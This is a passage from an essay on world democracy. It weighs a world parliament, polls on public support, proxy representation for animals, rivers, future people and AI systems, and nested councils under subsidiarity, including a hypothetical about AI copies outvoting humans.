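The formula alone would give India 17 seats and Iceland about 0.6, which the minimum raises to two. The forum offers this as one example among many and takes no position on the best allocation. Under this allocation, the 114 countries with two seats each would hold 38% of the seats with under 6% of the world's people. India and China together have about 36% of the people but would hold under 6% of the seats. Countries with four seats or fewer would have 23% of the population and 402 of the 600 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. That still improves on the General Assembly, where the least populous two-thirds of states have less than a tenth of the world's people.

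For comparison, a Maltese citizen has about nine times as much representation in the European Parliament as a German. Mondial (2023), a periodical on world federalism, describes Democracy Without Borders' proposal to keep the General Assembly as a second chamber. Small states would already have equal votes there, so if both chambers had to agree to a decision, there would be much less reason to favour small states so heavily in the other.

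### The objection that there is no global demos

David Miller, who prefers democratic units that encourage solidarity, has argued since the 1990s that the world cannot be such a unit. Besides voting, citizens moderate their demands, give reasons that opponents might accept, and tolerate losing, because they trust others to do the same. Miller thinks most of that trust comes from a shared national identity. A world electorate has no common language, few common news sources and no parties that compete everywhere, so its members might simply vote and resent the result.

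Surveys give some reason to doubt this. In the World Values Survey of 2010–2014, which covered 59 countries, 71% of respondents agreed that they saw themselves as world citizens. But agreeing did not commit them to anything, and most of them probably felt equally attached to their own country.

Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports an online survey of 22,029 adults in 31 countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted mostly in February and March 2026. Four in ten considered themselves more citizens of the world than of the country they lived in, up from a third in 2025. Slightly more said that their taxes should go towards solving global problems, and nearly two-thirds thought international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, such as pollution. Global Nation promotes international co-operation. The survey included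 no low-income countries, and in 15 of the 31 countries the samples were more urban and connected than the population. Agreement rose by six or seven percentage points in a year after several years of decline, so it could fall again, whereas Miller's argument concerns trust that lasts through defeats.

Another reply is that common institutions can create a public. In a 2025 survey in all 27 EU countries, more than thirty years after EU citizenship began, 75% of people felt they were EU citizens at least to some extent, although only 29% said "definitely". India holds national elections among people who speak hundreds of languages, so a common language can't be essential. But India also had a shared struggle for independence and has a government that taxes and spends, and a world parliament would start with neither.

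The solidarity a parliament needs probably depends on what it does. It would need a great deal to move a large share of income between continents, but less to set safety tests for AI models, because people can support a common rule for their own protection. Miller's objection is therefore much stronger against a full world government than against an assembly with a few defined tasks.

### Distance between voters and decisions

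Robert Dahl argued in a 1999 essay that international organisations could not be democratic. Larger political units can handle larger problems, but each citizen has less influence in them and must delegate more. Even in old democracies, Dahl pointed out, voters seldom control foreign policy, because few follow it closely and leaders often decide before the public has a view. He expected voters' control over an international body to be weaker still. He preferred to call such bodies systems of bargaining among officials, and to accept them where their benefits justified it, without pretending that they were democratic.

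The numbers support his point about distance. Under the Global Governance Forum's draft, each Indian member would represent about 86 million people, roughly as many as live in 32 constituencies of India's lower house. Few of them would ever meet their member or know how that member had voted.

Supporters can answer that Dahl compares a world parliament with a good national democracy, while the alternative is the present UN, where appointed diplomats each represent even more people. Elected members would be an improvement because voters could dismiss them. I think this reply works for powers that international bodies already have. It doesn't justify transferring more powers from national governments, because voters would lose the closer control they have over those powers now.

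Many people may not see a problem. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* surveyed around 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021 and found that most did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. They could be mistaken, but the finding suggests there is no strong popular demand for the reform.

### Whether justice requires common institutions

In his 2005 essay *The Problem of Global Justice*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people owe full social justice, including limits on inequality, only to fellow members of a state. A state forces its rules on its members and claims to act in their name, which makes them responsible for those rules. It therefore owes them a justification for the inequalities the rules produce. The translator and the townspeople have no such relationship. They have humanitarian duties to each other, such as helping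 in desperate need and respecting basic rights, but they don't owe each other a shared government or an equal share of wealth.

Critics reply that coercion and shared rules come in degrees. Trade rules and loan conditions can leave poor countries with little practical choice, and governments agree to them in their citizens' names. If such rules already exist, some duties beyond humanitarian aid may exist too.

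Even if Nagel is right, his argument shows only that justice does not require us to create world citizenship. People might still want it for safety, or to control the powers that international bodies already use. A world parliament with binding powers would also put people in the relationship that Nagel thinks creates demands for equality. He thought that effective global institutions would probably arise first in unjust forms, serving the most powerful states, before people could make them fairer.

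### Voters who cannot choose freely

Freedom House, an American organisation, grades countries on political rights. Democracy Without Borders calculated from these ratings that 41% of the world's people live in "not free" countries and another 40% in "partly free" ones. Many of them could not campaign, read critical news or vote safely in elections for a world parliament, so their rulers would in effect choose the members who represent them.

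The Global Governance Forum's draft lets national parliaments choose the members where a government will not allow popular elections. The choice must reflect that parliament's parties as closely as possible. This helps where an opposition has seats, but does nothing in a one-party state, and the Forum admits that members from such countries may differ little from the regime. It preferred this to waiting for every state to become democratic. It hopes that people who see their neighbours voting will press for elections in their own countries.

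The European example gives little support to that hope, because the six countries that founded the European assembly were all democracies when they appointed its first members. The Pan-African Parliament is a closer comparison, since the African Union includes many authoritarian governments. Its founding rules also require delegations to reflect the range of opinion in national parliaments. The forum credits that rule with some success, but direct elections to the parliament remain an aspiration. Some writers would begin with democracies alone, which would avoid the problem but exclude much of humanity. An advisory assembly could probably tolerate some members chosen by rulers. Their presence would be harder to defend in an assembly that can bind states, because unelected members could cast the deciding votes on laws for people who do vote freely.

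### Public support for a world parliament or government

The largest poll on the subject is Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026). In September 2025, the company Nira Data conducted an online survey asking 117,071 people in 101 countries whether they would support or oppose "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". Weighted by population, 40% were in favour, 27% were against and 33% chose neither. Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 countries but were a minority of respondents in most countries. The question did not mention taxes, powers or how countries would share the seats.

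Ghassim and Pauli tested how much support for a world government depends on how it is described. Between 2017 and 2021 they surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries and randomly assigned them different descriptions. Some read only the phrase, with no details. Some read that the government would represent people worldwide through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. Some read that it would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues" while national governments kept power over other issues. Some read both descriptions. Respondents chose from six answers, none of them neutral. The table shows the share in favour.

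| Description | Each country weighted equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| World government, no details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, the descriptions must have caused the difference of about twenty points in the middle column. These figures are so much higher than 40% partly because there was no neutral option. Excluding neutral answers from the larger poll raises support to 60%. The descriptions were also rather flattering, since they included free elections and limited powers but left out costs and the chance of being outvoted.

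It's less clear who the supporters are. Democracy Without Borders suggests that support comes from people with little power. In its poll, people with above-average incomes were strongly opposed, while those with the least education were among the most supportive. Global Nation found nearly the reverse, with richer and better-educated people the most internationalist. Their questions differed, but the contrast makes any simple explanation doubtful.

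Any one of five countries can block a Charter amendment, and in the larger poll opponents outnumbered supporters in three of them: the United States (35% to 27%), the United Kingdom (34% to 25%) and France (32% to 29%). Supporters led only in China and Russia, where voters cannot remove their government. Ghassim and Pauli's fullest description of the proposal won majority support in four of the five, but 55% of Americans still rejected it.

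## Representing animals, nature, future people and AI systems

A world parliament elected by human beings would still leave animals, nature, future people and perhaps AI systems unrepresented. An AI system might be able to vote, but the others would need a proxy, a person or body that speaks or votes for those who cannot do so themselves.

### Moral status, legal personhood and political membership

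A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, for example to own property or go to court. Political membership means belonging to the community in whose name a government acts. Having one of these does not guarantee having the others, though writers often move between them without distinguishing them. A company is a legal person, though few people think it has feelings. A tourist has full moral status and can sue a hotel but lacks political membership in the country they are visiting, while a newborn citizen has all three statuses but can't vote.

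Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), two political theorists at Queen's University in Canada, apply this distinction to animals. They think animals have some basic rights because of their moral status, while citizenship depends on the group an animal belongs to. The philosopher Alfonso Donoso argues that any being with relevant interests deserves legal and political representation, and that animals have such interests. His first premise is roughly the all-affected principle extended beyond humans, and it has the same gap that Miller found in the human version. A trout's capacity to suffer is a reason to consider its interests, but it takes a further argument to show that the trout should be represented in parliament.

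### What makes someone a legitimate proxy

Members of parliament get their authority from voters, learn what those voters want by talking to them, and lose their seats if they do badly. Trout can't vote or talk, so people must appoint a proxy for them, work out what trout need and judge whether the proxy has done the job.

Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024), in *Representing Animals*, suggest two conditions for speaking on another's behalf. The one represented must be unable to speak, and the relationship must be close enough for others to trust that the representative knows them well and acts in their interest. Parents usually meet these conditions for young children, as do close relatives for a patient in a coma. Politicians who claimed to represent animals would not, they argue, and rival groups would compete for the role. In Portugal, bullfighters already claim to be the bull's true representatives,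 on the grounds that fighting is its nature. The blog post *Voting and Representation* (2023) adds that proxies would decide for themselves what counts as a vote on the animals' behalf, since the animals could not contradict them.

Proxies for many animals can draw on evidence of what those animals want. Welfare scientists can measure how hard a pig or hen will work to reach food, bedding or company, and the results can contradict a proxy's claim that the animal is content. There is much less evidence to draw on for a river. Instruments can show that its water has warmed by two degrees, but not whether this is bad for the river itself or only for the things living in it. There is no direct evidence of what people not yet born will want, although it's safe to assume that they will want clean air and enough to eat. Proxies are therefore more credible on basic needs than on trade-offs.

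### Animals: citizens, denizens and sovereign communities

The best-known theory of animals as political members comes from the 2011 book *Zoopolis*, which sorts animals by their relationship with people instead of by their intelligence. Donaldson and Kymlicka, in *Political Animals*, a later essay, describe the three groups as follows:

- **Domesticated animals**, such as cows and dogs, would be citizens. Humans bred them for life in human society and closed off most of their alternatives, so humans owe them full membership, including health care and protection at work.
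- **Liminal animals**, such as rats, crows and urban coyotes, live among people without joining their society. They would be denizens, with a right to live in the area and to be left in peace, but no claim to public services.
- **Wild animals** in remote places would form sovereign communities. Humans would give up many of their claims to these territories and deal with the inhabitants through something like diplomacy.

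Cows would not vote as citizens under the two theorists' proposal. The theorists point to sanctuaries for former farm animals, where staff watch how the animals use the space and respond by, for example, enlarging a pond or adding shelters. They also apply the theory to their own city, Kingston in Ontario. The city could not build a road that cut beavers or coyotes off from what they need, but it could use deterrents to keep coyotes away from people and pets.

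They describe a troop of olive baboons to show that animals have politics of their own. After tuberculosis killed the troop's dominant males, the survivors became more tolerant. Young males who joined from other troops learned this behaviour, and it outlasted the original survivors. This is good evidence that baboons pass on social habits, but making policy with humans would require much more.

Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that animals may be our moral equals and finds the idea of treating them as denizens promising. But he thinks citizens must also be equal as lawmakers. People and animals can perhaps share decisions in a sanctuary, but not in the national parliament that decides what sanctuaries may do. He expects any treaty with wild animals to be, in practice, a treaty between states. He seems right, so animals would need human proxies in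 decisions above the level of a sanctuary.

The philosopher Ioan-Radu Motoarcă proposes that appointed representatives vote on behalf of animals. According to *Should animals have voting rights?* (Oxford University Press, 2024), a summary of his article, they would vote only on matters of animal welfare, such as farming methods, fishing rules and pet care. On disputed environmental policies, they would either abstain or use their best judgement. To the objection that animals are not competent to vote, he replies that there is no agreed test of competence for humans either.

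Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist at the University of Sheffield, outlines a more detailed plan in a symposium that also includes Milburn's *Sentientist politics gone wild* (2020). He wants dedicated animal representatives in the legislature because legislators who also answer to humans would neglect animals. The representatives would train in listening, spend time with the animals and face periodic elections. Citizens' assemblies, groups of people chosen by lottery to study an issue, could serve as the electorate and examine each candidate's record, so someone could dismiss a bad representative. Cochrane includes wild animals because fishing, farming and fuel use already affect their lives. He rejects sovereignty for them because leaving them alone also means leaving them to suffer when people could help.

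Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan pose a dilemma for all such schemes. If animals' interests are as simple as supporters assume, legislators can write them into a constitution and nobody needs to vote on them. If the interests are complicated, we can't trust the proxies to know them. The first half is persuasive for cruelty, since a right not to be tortured should not depend on this year's majority. It is less persuasive for the temperature of the water that a data centre returns to a river, because legislators can't set that figure in a constitution and somebody has to weigh harm to fish against cooling costs.

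In *When Animals Enter the Demos*, Paaske and Martin (2026) support including animals but find two further problems. The Conflict Problem is that animals' interests clash with each other as well as with ours. For example, wind turbines kill birds now but slow the warming that would harm many more animals later, so a proxy for "animals" would have to choose which animals to protect. The Numbers Problem is that there are trillions of wild animals. If even one trillion had votes equal to ours, eight billion humans would have under 1% of the total. Supporters could give animals a fixed number of seats, but they would then need to explain why a being whose interests count equally should have so small a share of a vote.

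The people who would bear the burdens of these proposals also have to accept them. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, worries that the burdens would fall hardest on rural, coastal and Indigenous communities, who depend most on land and animals. He also notes that women and other excluded groups fought for their own inclusion, which animals cannot do. He is somewhat reassured that most societies accept young children and people with severe disabilities as full members without any such campaign. But the comparison is weaker for animals such as trout, since few people feel the attachment to them that comes from having been a child or loved one.

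### Nature: a parliament or a day in court

A river probably has no experiences, but the Planetary Democrats, a political association in Hamburg, think it should have representatives. Their *Political Representation of Nature* (2024) asks readers to imagine that Earth lay within the territory of a far superior alien species. It argues that we would still demand a say, so inferior abilities can't be a reason to exclude anyone. The example shows that intelligence is the wrong test, but another test could still apply, because the humans in it, unlike a rock, can suffer and object.

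The association's main proposal is a Planetary Parliament with 400 seats, 50 for each of eight groups: plants, fungi, animals, microorganisms, rocks, waters, the atmosphere and ice. A lottery among all the world's citizens would fill half the seats. Voters would elect experts to the other half from lists drawn up by civil society organisations, which would nominate people outside their own membership. All 400 parliamentarians would train for the work and swear to act only in the interests of the beings they represent. There would be no governing party. The eight groups would introduce bills, and the parliament would elect a commission to carry out the laws.

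The Planetary Parliament would work beside a UN parliamentary assembly. The assembly would make law about relations between humans, such as labour standards and schooling, and the Planetary Parliament would make law about relations between all natural beings. A law that affected both areas would need the approval of both bodies, and it would fail if they still disagreed after three readings and a conciliation committee. On a law purely about natural beings, the Planetary Parliament could overrule the assembly's objection with the same type of majority the assembly had used to object, either absolute or two-thirds. If it was unclear which kind of law a bill was, the International Court of Justice would decide.

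The court would probably become the most powerful part of the system, because nearly every environmental law also affects human livelihoods. A limit on how much water the data centre may draw affects both the trout and the town's jobs, and the judges would decide, by how they classified it, whether the human assembly could block it. The equal seats are also hard to justify. Ice would get as many seats as all animals together, and members for microorganisms would have to represent the cholera bacterium if they took their oath literally. The association recognises that representatives need a way to compare such interests, but doesn't have one.

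The paper also acknowledges that nature cannot vote its representatives out, but argues that people are often unhappy with ordinary politicians too. This does not resolve the accountability problem, because unhappy voters can remove those politicians.

The Planetary Parliament would need the same UN decisions that a parliamentary assembly would, and the association doesn't expect them soon. It therefore suggests starting in the EU, where the president of the European Commission could create commissioners for natural beings and for ecosystems without changing any treaty. A group of 16 experts could later grow into an elected chamber.

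New Zealand took a more modest approach in its *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which makes the Whanganui River a legal person and creates an office of two people to act in its name. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of them, the Crown nominates the other, and the two sides appoint both jointly. The office-holders must act in the river's interests and report to the iwi. They serve three-year terms, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River*, so the nominators have a regular chance to replace a poor representative.

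The office can argue for the river but cannot veto decisions that affect it. Under some statutes, officials making those decisions must "recognise and provide for" the river's status, while under others they need only pay it particular regard. They must explain in writing how they did so, and they may treat the status as decisive. The Act does not change existing private property rights or any rights to water. If the data centre stood on the Whanganui, the river's two representatives could argue against the water permit and go to court, but they could still lose.

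The Act also settled a historical Māori claim and included a Crown apology, so its purpose was not only environmental. Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, warns that the river's status will remain a "bicultural compromise" unless it lets Māori exercise real authority over ancestral lands and waters. On this view, the right to speak for a river comes from a people's long relationship with it, which is a stronger basis than most proxies have and would be hard to reproduce for the atmosphere.

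Spain's Law 19/2022 made the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon on the south-eastern coast, a legal person after more than 600,000 people signed a petition. The lagoon has rights to exist, evolve naturally, and be protected and restored. Committees of officials, local citizens and scientists look after it, but anyone may also go to court in its name. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in November 2024. Because anyone can sue, no small group can prevent a case by failing to act, but people with opposite aims can also sue on the lagoon's behalf. In Canada, a parliamentary report has proposed that the government consider similar status for the St Lawrence, according to the Canadian Environmental Network's *Personhood for the St. Lawrence River*.

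### Future people

Future people will have moral status, but nobody can consult them, and our decisions partly determine who they will be. They raise the Numbers Problem again. If 100 million people are born each year for the next thousand years, they will outnumber the eight billion alive today by more than twelve to one. Governments have responded by creating offices that represent future people but cannot outvote people alive today.

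The best-known commissioner for future generations is in Wales, where ministers appoint one for a single seven-year term under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner advises public bodies, can investigate how well they consider the long term, and can make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to the same goal, and it must publish its response. The commissioner cannot block decisions or impose fines.

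The record is mixed. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental effects, so it is impossible to tell how much Howe's objections contributed. That year, campaigners against a school closure tried to rely on the Act in the High Court. The judge refused to let the case proceed, finding the Act's duties deliberately vague and aspirational.

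Offices with stronger powers to represent future people have not lasted. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could in effect delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. Parliament appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 with wide powers to investigate environmental harm, but a new constitutional order reduced the post to that of a deputy in 2012. Two cases are weak evidence, and Hungary's government was reorganising many institutions at the time. Still, future people cannot protest when a parliament abolishes their representative, so an office that obstructs today's majority needs constitutional protection.

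### AI systems as members

Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg asked in 2022 what an AI system would need to belong to the demos. They argue that being affected by decisions or subject to them is not enough, because laws already affect and regulate software, so they add two tests.

A system passes the test of patiency if it has interests that deserve political concern. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg require a capacity for conscious experience, such as pleasure or pain, because a chess program, and in a sense a virus, can have a goal without caring whether it achieves it. They reject the stricter requirement of being able to plan a life, because it would imply that young children's interests don't count.

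The test of agency comes from the all-subjected principle. The weak version of the principle requires only that a system be a legal person, a status any legislature can grant. The strong version also requires the system to be able to follow the law and recognise its authority as legitimate, which takes moral judgement. The paper concludes that a plausible account needs both patiency and agency, which gives four cases, since a system may have both, patiency alone, agency alone or neither.

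| AI system | Conscious experience | Moral and legal judgement | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | No | No claim |
| Feels pain but cannot reason about law | Yes | No | Its interests count, and it needs a proxy |
| Reasons about law but feels nothing | No | Yes | No claim of its own |
| Both | Yes | Yes | A serious claim to a vote |

When Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg wrote, software had trouble even with the vaguer parts of traffic law. Today's language models interpret legal texts well, so most of the uncertainty is now about consciousness. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They judged none of the systems a strong candidate for being conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that is. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way,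 because it learned from human descriptions of feelings and its developer can train it to affirm or deny them, which would also make the developer a poor proxy for the model.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic" personality for advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia the same year, which was mostly publicity. Under the weak version of the agency test, laws like Utah's would settle the question of AI personhood. This is a reason to doubt the weak version, because legislatures that allowed slavery once denied legal personhood to human beings.

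### The copying problem

Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and gives one AI system an equal vote. The system then copies itself, each copy also gets a vote, and the number of copies keeps doubling.

| Doublings | AI voters | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | almost none |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01% |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 9% |
| 23 | about 8.4 million | 46% |
| 24 | about 16.8 million | 63% |

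If the number of copies doubled every hour, the AI would have a majority within a day, but four hours before reaching it, the AI would still have under a tenth of the votes. Anyone who could pay for the computers could buy the election. Human populations also grow, but slowly, and children don't reliably vote like their parents.

The copies could instead share the original's single vote. That works while they are identical, but copies that spend years in different jobs may come to want different things. If they are conscious, each could fairly object to having only a 16.8-millionth of a vote.

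In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, part of a wider argument about who should control very powerful AI, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) tentatively propose that an international body weight countries' votes roughly by population at the start and then fix the weights. If every person had a vote instead, whichever country expanded its population fastest could seize power, either with digital citizens or with human children born from artificial wombs and raised by robots. Fixed weights would prevent this, because a country that created a billion digital citizens would gain no extra votes. Equal votes for every country would also prevent it, but would favour small countries as heavily as the UN General Assembly does.

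MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the weights would drift from actual populations. Two countries might each start with 50 million people and 50 votes. If, over a century, one grew to 100 million through immigration and the other shrank to 25 million, each person in the smaller country would have four times as much voting power as each person in the larger one, although nobody had cheated. Revising the weights every ten years would correct this, but officials would first have to decide whom to count, which brings back the copying problem. Limiting how fast any country's weight could rise might be a reasonable compromise. MacAskill and Hadshar want the arrangement to be temporary, partly because they doubt that anyone can design it well now.

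Fixed weights also have no effect inside a country. One reader of the note comments that factions within a democracy could race to multiply and so capture the country's share of the global vote. Each member country would therefore still need its own rule about copies.

### Do proxies give someone extra votes?

Every proposal for proxy votes faces the objection that the votes really belong to humans. A critic quoted by Nature World News (2024) says that voting on an animal's behalf would give an extra vote to the person who casts it. The objection applies even more strongly to whoever appoints the proxies. Suppose a government holds 45 of the 100 seats in a parliament and appoints 20 additional members to represent animals and rivers. If those members vote with the government, it controls 65 of 120 seats and has gained a majority without winning any more voters.

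| Proxy | Who chooses it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Motoarcă's animal representatives | The political parties, by agreement | Vote on animal welfare |
| Planetary Parliament | A lottery for half, voters for half | Make law |
| Whanganui River's office | The iwi and the Crown | Speak at hearings and go to court |
| Mar Menor's defenders | Officials and citizens for the committees, nobody for lawsuits | Monitor the lagoon and go to court |
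| Welsh commissioner | Welsh ministers | Investigate and recommend |

None of the proxies that already exist has a vote in a legislature.

Choosing the 20 members by lottery would remove the government's advantage. About nine of them would support it, the same share as in the wider public, so it would have 54 of the 120 seats, still 45%. But a random sample of the public will probably begin with the same indifference to trout that led reformers to want proxies. The case for a lottery therefore depends on the oath, the training and the evidence changing how members vote. The objection would still apply to the elected half of the Planetary Parliament, because the organisations that drew up the lists would control who could stand.

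Another reply is to give proxies a power of delay instead of a vote. In 2009 the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed that a third of a legislature's members could postpone a law that threatened future generations until after the next election, or force a referendum on it. The proxies would be elected members, so no one would have to appoint them, and voters would make the final decision. An opposition party could abuse the power to stall laws it disliked for other reasons. The power would also be little use against harm caused by inaction, since delaying a climate law delays the remedy. A permanent veto would make both problems worse and give its holder far more influence than an extra vote would.

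Court review adds no votes either, and it suits the constitutional rights that Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan prefer. Judges can check whether officials considered the river's interests and gave reasons, and they can enforce a minimum such as a ban on cruelty. The Welsh school case suggests that judges need precise duties to enforce. Even with precise duties, they would have no set way to weigh a wind farm's benefits against the birds it kills.

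When those being represented, such as rivers and future people, cannot object to what their representatives do or dismiss them, delay and court review seem better than proxy votes. They would protect less than votes, because a determined majority could wait out the delay, give its reasons and go ahead. For the data centre, the river's guardians might hold up the water permit for a year and make the officials publish their evidence about the trout, but the officials could then approve the site.

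## Joining local councils to a global level

A system with several levels needs a way to decide which level handles what. Most proposals rely on subsidiarity, the rule that the lowest level able to handle a matter effectively should decide it. The Whanganui's two representatives can argue before officials in New Zealand, for example, but no river office or town could set safety rules for an AI model that people use worldwide.

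### Two reasons for deciding locally

Subsidiarity became a familiar word in the early 1990s, when the drafters of the Maastricht treaty used it to calm fears that the European Union would centralise power. The idea is older, and E-International Relations, an academic website, traces it to Catholic social thought, which holds that individuals and families have an autonomy and dignity that rulers must respect.

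In *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in International Law*, the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal treats subsidiarity as a requirement that anyone who wants to centralise authority justify it. Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, specify that this authority is final, meaning that no other body can replace the decision with its own, so a village council that only carries out someone else's plan doesn't have it.

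The rule has two main justifications. The first is that people near a problem usually know more about it and their mistakes harm fewer people, so a task should move to a higher body only when that body would do it better. The second is that people have an interest in running their own affairs, even if a distant expert would run them slightly better.

The two grounds agree about rubbish collection but can conflict elsewhere. Suppose a national agency could supply the valley's water 2% more cheaply than the valley can. On effectiveness alone, the agency should take over the job, but self-rule is a reason to keep it local unless the gain is much larger. The principle doesn't specify how much larger, which is a political judgement, or who is closest to a decision. According to *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, the "closest" people and the "most affected" people may not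 be the same. The town is closest to the data centre, but a translator abroad may lose more from the model, so the boundary problem arises here too.

### Federations, polycentric systems and pyramids

Subsidiarity is a rule for dividing up tasks, and at least three different structures can use it.

In a federation such as Germany or India, a constitution divides powers between a central government and regional ones. Voters elect both directly, and a court usually settles disputes between them.

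In polycentric governance, many bodies of different sizes make decisions independently. Their territories and tasks overlap, and they adjust to one another through agreements, competition and the courts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, provided much of the evidence for it. In the 1970s, Ostrom and her colleagues compared police forces across American cities. Small and medium-sized forces generally patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones, but expensive services such as crime laboratories worked better when several forces shared them, so the best size depended on the task. Ostrom later argued that cities, regions and firms should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, though she accepted that their efforts would not be enough without one.

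Nested councils, such as Kashtan's circles, form a pyramid in which each level chooses only the one directly above it. Ordinary people therefore have a close connection to the first level but a very indirect one to the top.

### Planetary bodies with one job each

Blake and Gilman, in *Children of a Modest Star*, apply subsidiarity to the whole Earth. They argue that for a problem such as a pandemic or a changing climate, the smallest unit able to manage it is the planet. Global institutions now answer to member states, so nobody in them is responsible for the planet as such. Their alternative, planetary subsidiarity, has three main levels:

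- **Planetary bodies** would keep the Earth habitable for humans and other species.
- **National governments** would look after economic development and redistribution.
- **Local bodies** would put these aims into practice in a way that suits local conditions and preferences.

Blake and Gilman want a separate body for each problem, such as climate change, pandemics or biodiversity loss, and reject a general world government. Experts would be central to decisions and would answer to "new forms of democratic publics" instead of states. Their list of planetary challenges includes AI only with a "maybe", so it isn't clear that AI would get its own body.

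The case for the scheme rests mostly on effectiveness. Local bodies can adapt planetary aims, but they lack final authority in Da Silva and Weinstock's sense. Single-purpose bodies are less threatening than a world state, but their jobs overlap. A hydroelectric dam lowers emissions but destroys habitat, so the climate body might approve it and the biodiversity body forbid it, and there would be no general government above them to settle the dispute. A planetary climate body could also claim authority over most of a national economy, since nearly everything uses energy.

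Somebody therefore has to settle disputes about which level should act, and whoever does so gains a lot of power. The EU has the longest experience of this. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity, the European Commission must review it. Parliaments reached that threshold three times in the first decade after the procedure began in 2009, and the Commission withdrew one of the three drafts. The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law on the same ground, but it never did so in the thirty years after Maastricht. The laws may mostly have been justified, but the court is also an EU institution, and judges are reluctant to overrule legislators on a question as open as whether a higher level would do something "better". Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015) likewise conclude in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*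 that the principle leaves important disputes unresolved. A global version would need a referee appointed by both levels, because requiring centralisers to justify moving a power upward has little effect if they also judge whether the justification is good enough.

### How nested councils would work

In *Decision-Making in a Good Society*, the American political scientist Stephen Shalom (2021) describes nested councils for a society without capitalism. Every adult would belong to a primary council small enough for real discussion. Each primary council would decide matters that affect only, or overwhelmingly, its own members. When a decision affects several councils, each would send a delegate to a second-level council, which could send a delegate to a third-level council.

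Shalom prefers nested councils to fully independent communities because of cases like the data centre. An upstream community might expand an industry that pollutes the river and harms everyone downstream. If the communities were independent, it could refuse any agreement, but in a nested system a council for the whole river could outvote it.

Members would seek consensus and take a majority vote if they failed to reach it. Kashtan requires unanimity at every level. Shalom objects that under unanimity one person could stop a society from building an abortion clinic. He also rejects supermajority requirements, arguing that 12% of a group should not be able to override the other 88%.

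In some council systems, delegates must vote as their home council has told them. This gives the home council tight control, but the delegates can't respond to anything they hear, and Shalom points out that computer messages could replace them. In his proposal, delegates should try to reflect their council's views but are free to use their own judgement. The other council members know their delegate personally and see them constantly. Members also take turns as delegate and can recall one at any time. Higher councils could meet online, so nobody would have to move away.

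Recall rules get harder to design as more levels of councils are added. A delegate at the sixth level has risen through five councils. If the original neighbourhood council can recall that delegate, as in Kashtan's design, a few dozen people can remove someone who represents hundreds of millions. Ordinary members cannot directly remove the delegate if only the fifth-level council has that power.

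### The arithmetic of six levels

Shalom's examples use councils of 25 and 40 for single countries. An earlier version, which Econlib (2008) quotes, allowed up to 50 members. If everyone in the world, about 8.2 billion people, joined a council of 50, there would be 164 million primary councils. Each would send one delegate to one of 3.28 million second-level councils. With councils of 50 at each further level, the sixth level would be a single council of about 26 delegates, or about 18 if only adults took part.

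The pyramid has surprisingly few levels, but each of the 26 members at the top would represent more than 300 million people and be chosen only by the 50 members of a fifth-level council. In the Global Governance Forum's draft for a world parliament, even a member from India would represent only about 86 million people, who could vote for that member directly.

Nesting can also let a small minority win. Suppose that every council decides by a bare majority and binds its delegate to the result. In a council of 50, a bare majority is 26, or 52%. A second-level council then needs only 26 of its 50 delegates, each of whom needs only 26 supporters at home, so 52% of 52%, or about 27%, can carry it. The share keeps shrinking at each level. At the top, 14 of the 26 delegates are enough:

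0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 × (14 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.0205

| Level | Number of councils | Smallest share of the people below who can carry a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 million | 52% |
| 2 | 3.28 million | 27% |
| 3 | 65,600 | 14% |
| 4 | 1,312 | 7.3% |
| 5 | about 26 | 3.8% |
| 6 | 1 | 2.0% |

In the extreme case, about 170 million people could decide for 8.2 billion. This would almost never happen by chance, because the supporters would have to number exactly 26 in each council they win and be absent everywhere else. Milder distortions are common, and they also occur in ordinary elections. Shalom gives an example with five regions of 20 voters each, in which a party with 44 of the 100 voters wins three of the five seats. Each additional level of councils can make such a distortion larger.

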